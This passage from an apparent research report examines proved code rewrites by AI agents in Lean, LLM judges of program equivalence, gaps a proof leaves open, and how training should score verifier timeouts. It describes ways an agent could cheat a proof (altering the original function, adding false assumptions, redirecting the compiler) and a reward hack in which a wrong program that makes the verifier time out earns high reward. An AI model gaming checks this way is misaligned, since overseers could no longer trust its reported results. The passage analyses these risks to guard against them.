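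The largest speedups, up to 128,292 times, came from replacing summation loops with formulas. Lean's ordinary whole numbers have no size limit, so n × (n + 1) / 2 matches the loop for every n. In C with 32-bit numbers, the multiplication can overflow, so a proof attempt that modeled those numbers accurately would fail.

The method also offers a safe way to use a shortcut that works only for some inputs. An agent can prove that a fast function g equals f whenever a condition P holds, and then use

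h(x) = g(x) if P(x) is true, and f(x) otherwise.

Adding the condition x ≤ 7 makes the three-term bit counter a correct optimization, because the original loop handles larger numbers. The check requires one extra comparison per call.

Few real applications exist in Lean, so the researchers had agents translate C, C++, Go and Rust programs into it. In 17 translated applications, the agents produced 92 proved rewrites, all faster than the functions they replaced. The whole applications ran only 1.12 times as fast as before, because they spent most of their time in other code. Even with the rewrites, they were about 15% as fast as the original programs. For someone who already has a C program, translating it to Lean would slow it down far more than the proved rewrites would speed it up.

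An agent could also try to cheat on the proof by changing the original function, adding a false assumption, or telling the compiler to run different code from the code in the proof. The researchers therefore checked each submission in a fresh copy of the project, required the original code to be identical byte for byte, and allowed only three standard axioms. Users still have to trust Lean's compiler, because the proof is about the Lean program, not the machine code.

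### Could a language model judge equivalence instead?

A language model can give a verdict on whether any two programs are equivalent, even programs with loops, but it can be wrong. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested such verdicts in *EquiBench*, on program pairs that included 400 in x86-64 assembly. They produced the assembly pairs with STOKE, and the programs average 14 lines each. They labeled a pair equivalent if STOKE's verifier proved it, and inequivalent if the two programs gave different results on a test. Half of the pairs were equivalent, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

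The thesis has the later results, for 19 models released up to April 2025. On the assembly pairs, o3-mini did best with 84.5%, followed by o4-mini with 83.0%, and the average was 66.7%. Most of the errors of the four models below were in one direction:

| Model | Correct on equivalent pairs | Correct on inequivalent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 69.5% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.5% | 99.0% |
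| o1-mini | 50.0% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.0% | 94.5% |

On pairs like those in the benchmark, o3-mini would reject about three in ten good rewrites but accept only one wrong rewrite in 200, which is the right balance for a filter. However, every inequivalent pair in the benchmark had already failed a test, so the 99.5% figure is little evidence of how well o3-mini would catch the errors that matter most here, the ones that tests miss.

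Wrong candidates from SuperCoder may also look more convincing than the benchmark's pairs. Wei found that models tend to call two programs equivalent if their text is similar, and SuperCoder edits gcc's assembly rather than writing from scratch. In an example from Li and colleagues, o3-mini correctly recognized two GPU programs as equivalent. The researchers then removed an instruction that makes parallel threads wait for each other, so a thread could read data before another had written it. o3-mini still called the programs equivalent, and it made the same mistake when they removed a different wait instruction. It corrected itself only after a hint about the missing instructions.

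These scores are old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra's results in *sail-x86* suggest that newer models reason much better about short assembly. The solver reached a verdict on 755 of the model's rewrites, and 714 of them were correct. That was a different task, however, because the model chose which changes to propose. Nearly all its errors also came from one oversight, and a model may well repeat an oversight like that when it judges code instead of writing it.

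A language-model judge can still accept incorrect code when it is combined with a limited formal check. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* reports a false-acceptance rate of 33.8% for T-LLM, a 2026 system that pairs a bounded checker with a language-model judge. Having the model write a proof or suggest an invariant is safer, because a program can then check its work.

### What a proof leaves out

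Someone has to decide which registers and memory a rewrite must preserve. EquiBench compares only the registers named as outputs. Under that definition, the list-adding function `total`, which overwrites %rbx, would count as equivalent to a version that preserves %rbx.

*sail-x86* instead works backward through the surrounding function to find every register and flag that later code might read. If it is unclear whether the code reads a register, the analysis treats the register as read. The check also compares memory, so a rewrite that no longer stored a stack canary would fail if the memory window included the canary's stack slot.

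Even a careful list can leave out security requirements. Encryption code often overwrites registers that held a secret key before it returns. If no later code reads those registers, a rewrite that deletes this step will still pass the proof, and the key stays in the processor for longer. Encryption code may also need to take the same time for every key, and a proof about final values doesn't cover timing. The processor model also has gaps. *sail-x86* doesn't yet cover Intel's CET, a set of protections that includes a second copy of return addresses to detect tampering.

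A proof doesn't ensure that the code will run on the same machines either. The researchers handled this separately, by having the assembler reject any instruction newer than the instruction set the original block was written for. The same quick check on SuperCoder's output would show how often the model uses instructions that gcc wasn't allowed to use.

### How should training reward a timeout?

If a verifier replaces the tests in SuperCoder's reward, training has to give some score to candidates that the verifier can't decide. Suppose the model can choose between two kinds of rewrite:

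- An ambitious one is 1.5 times as fast and correct 95% of the time, but the verifier can decide only half of the cases.
- A cautious one is 1.05 times as fast, and the verifier proves it 98% of the time and refutes it otherwise.

The average rewards would be:

| Reward for a timeout | Ambitious | Cautious | Copy of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, like a wrong program | 0.71 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
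| The speedup, like a correct program | 1.46 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| 1, like a copy | 1.21 | 1.03 | 1.00 |

Scoring a timeout as 0 teaches the model to make small edits that are easy to prove correct. But counting it as a success creates a new way to cheat, because a wrong program that ran twice as fast and always made the verifier time out would earn a reward of 2.

Scoring it as 1 avoids both problems in this example. It also matches what a careful user would do, which is to keep the baseline when there is no proof. A program that always times out would then earn no more than a copy of the baseline.

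Fang and colleagues don't say how they score a timeout, though their formula suggests that it counts as a failure. Their speed reward also weakens the incentive to make small edits, because it gives very little for a small speedup. With U and γ both equal to 2 and a timeout counted as 0, the ambitious rewrite would earn an average of 0.12 and the cautious one 0.002.

It is unclear how strongly the proof requirement pushes agents toward small edits in practice. The agents working in Lean proved some drastic changes correct, but half of the functions sped up by 12% or less. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* proposes running the same agents with and without the proof requirement. This would show which optimizations they avoid because they can't prove them correct.
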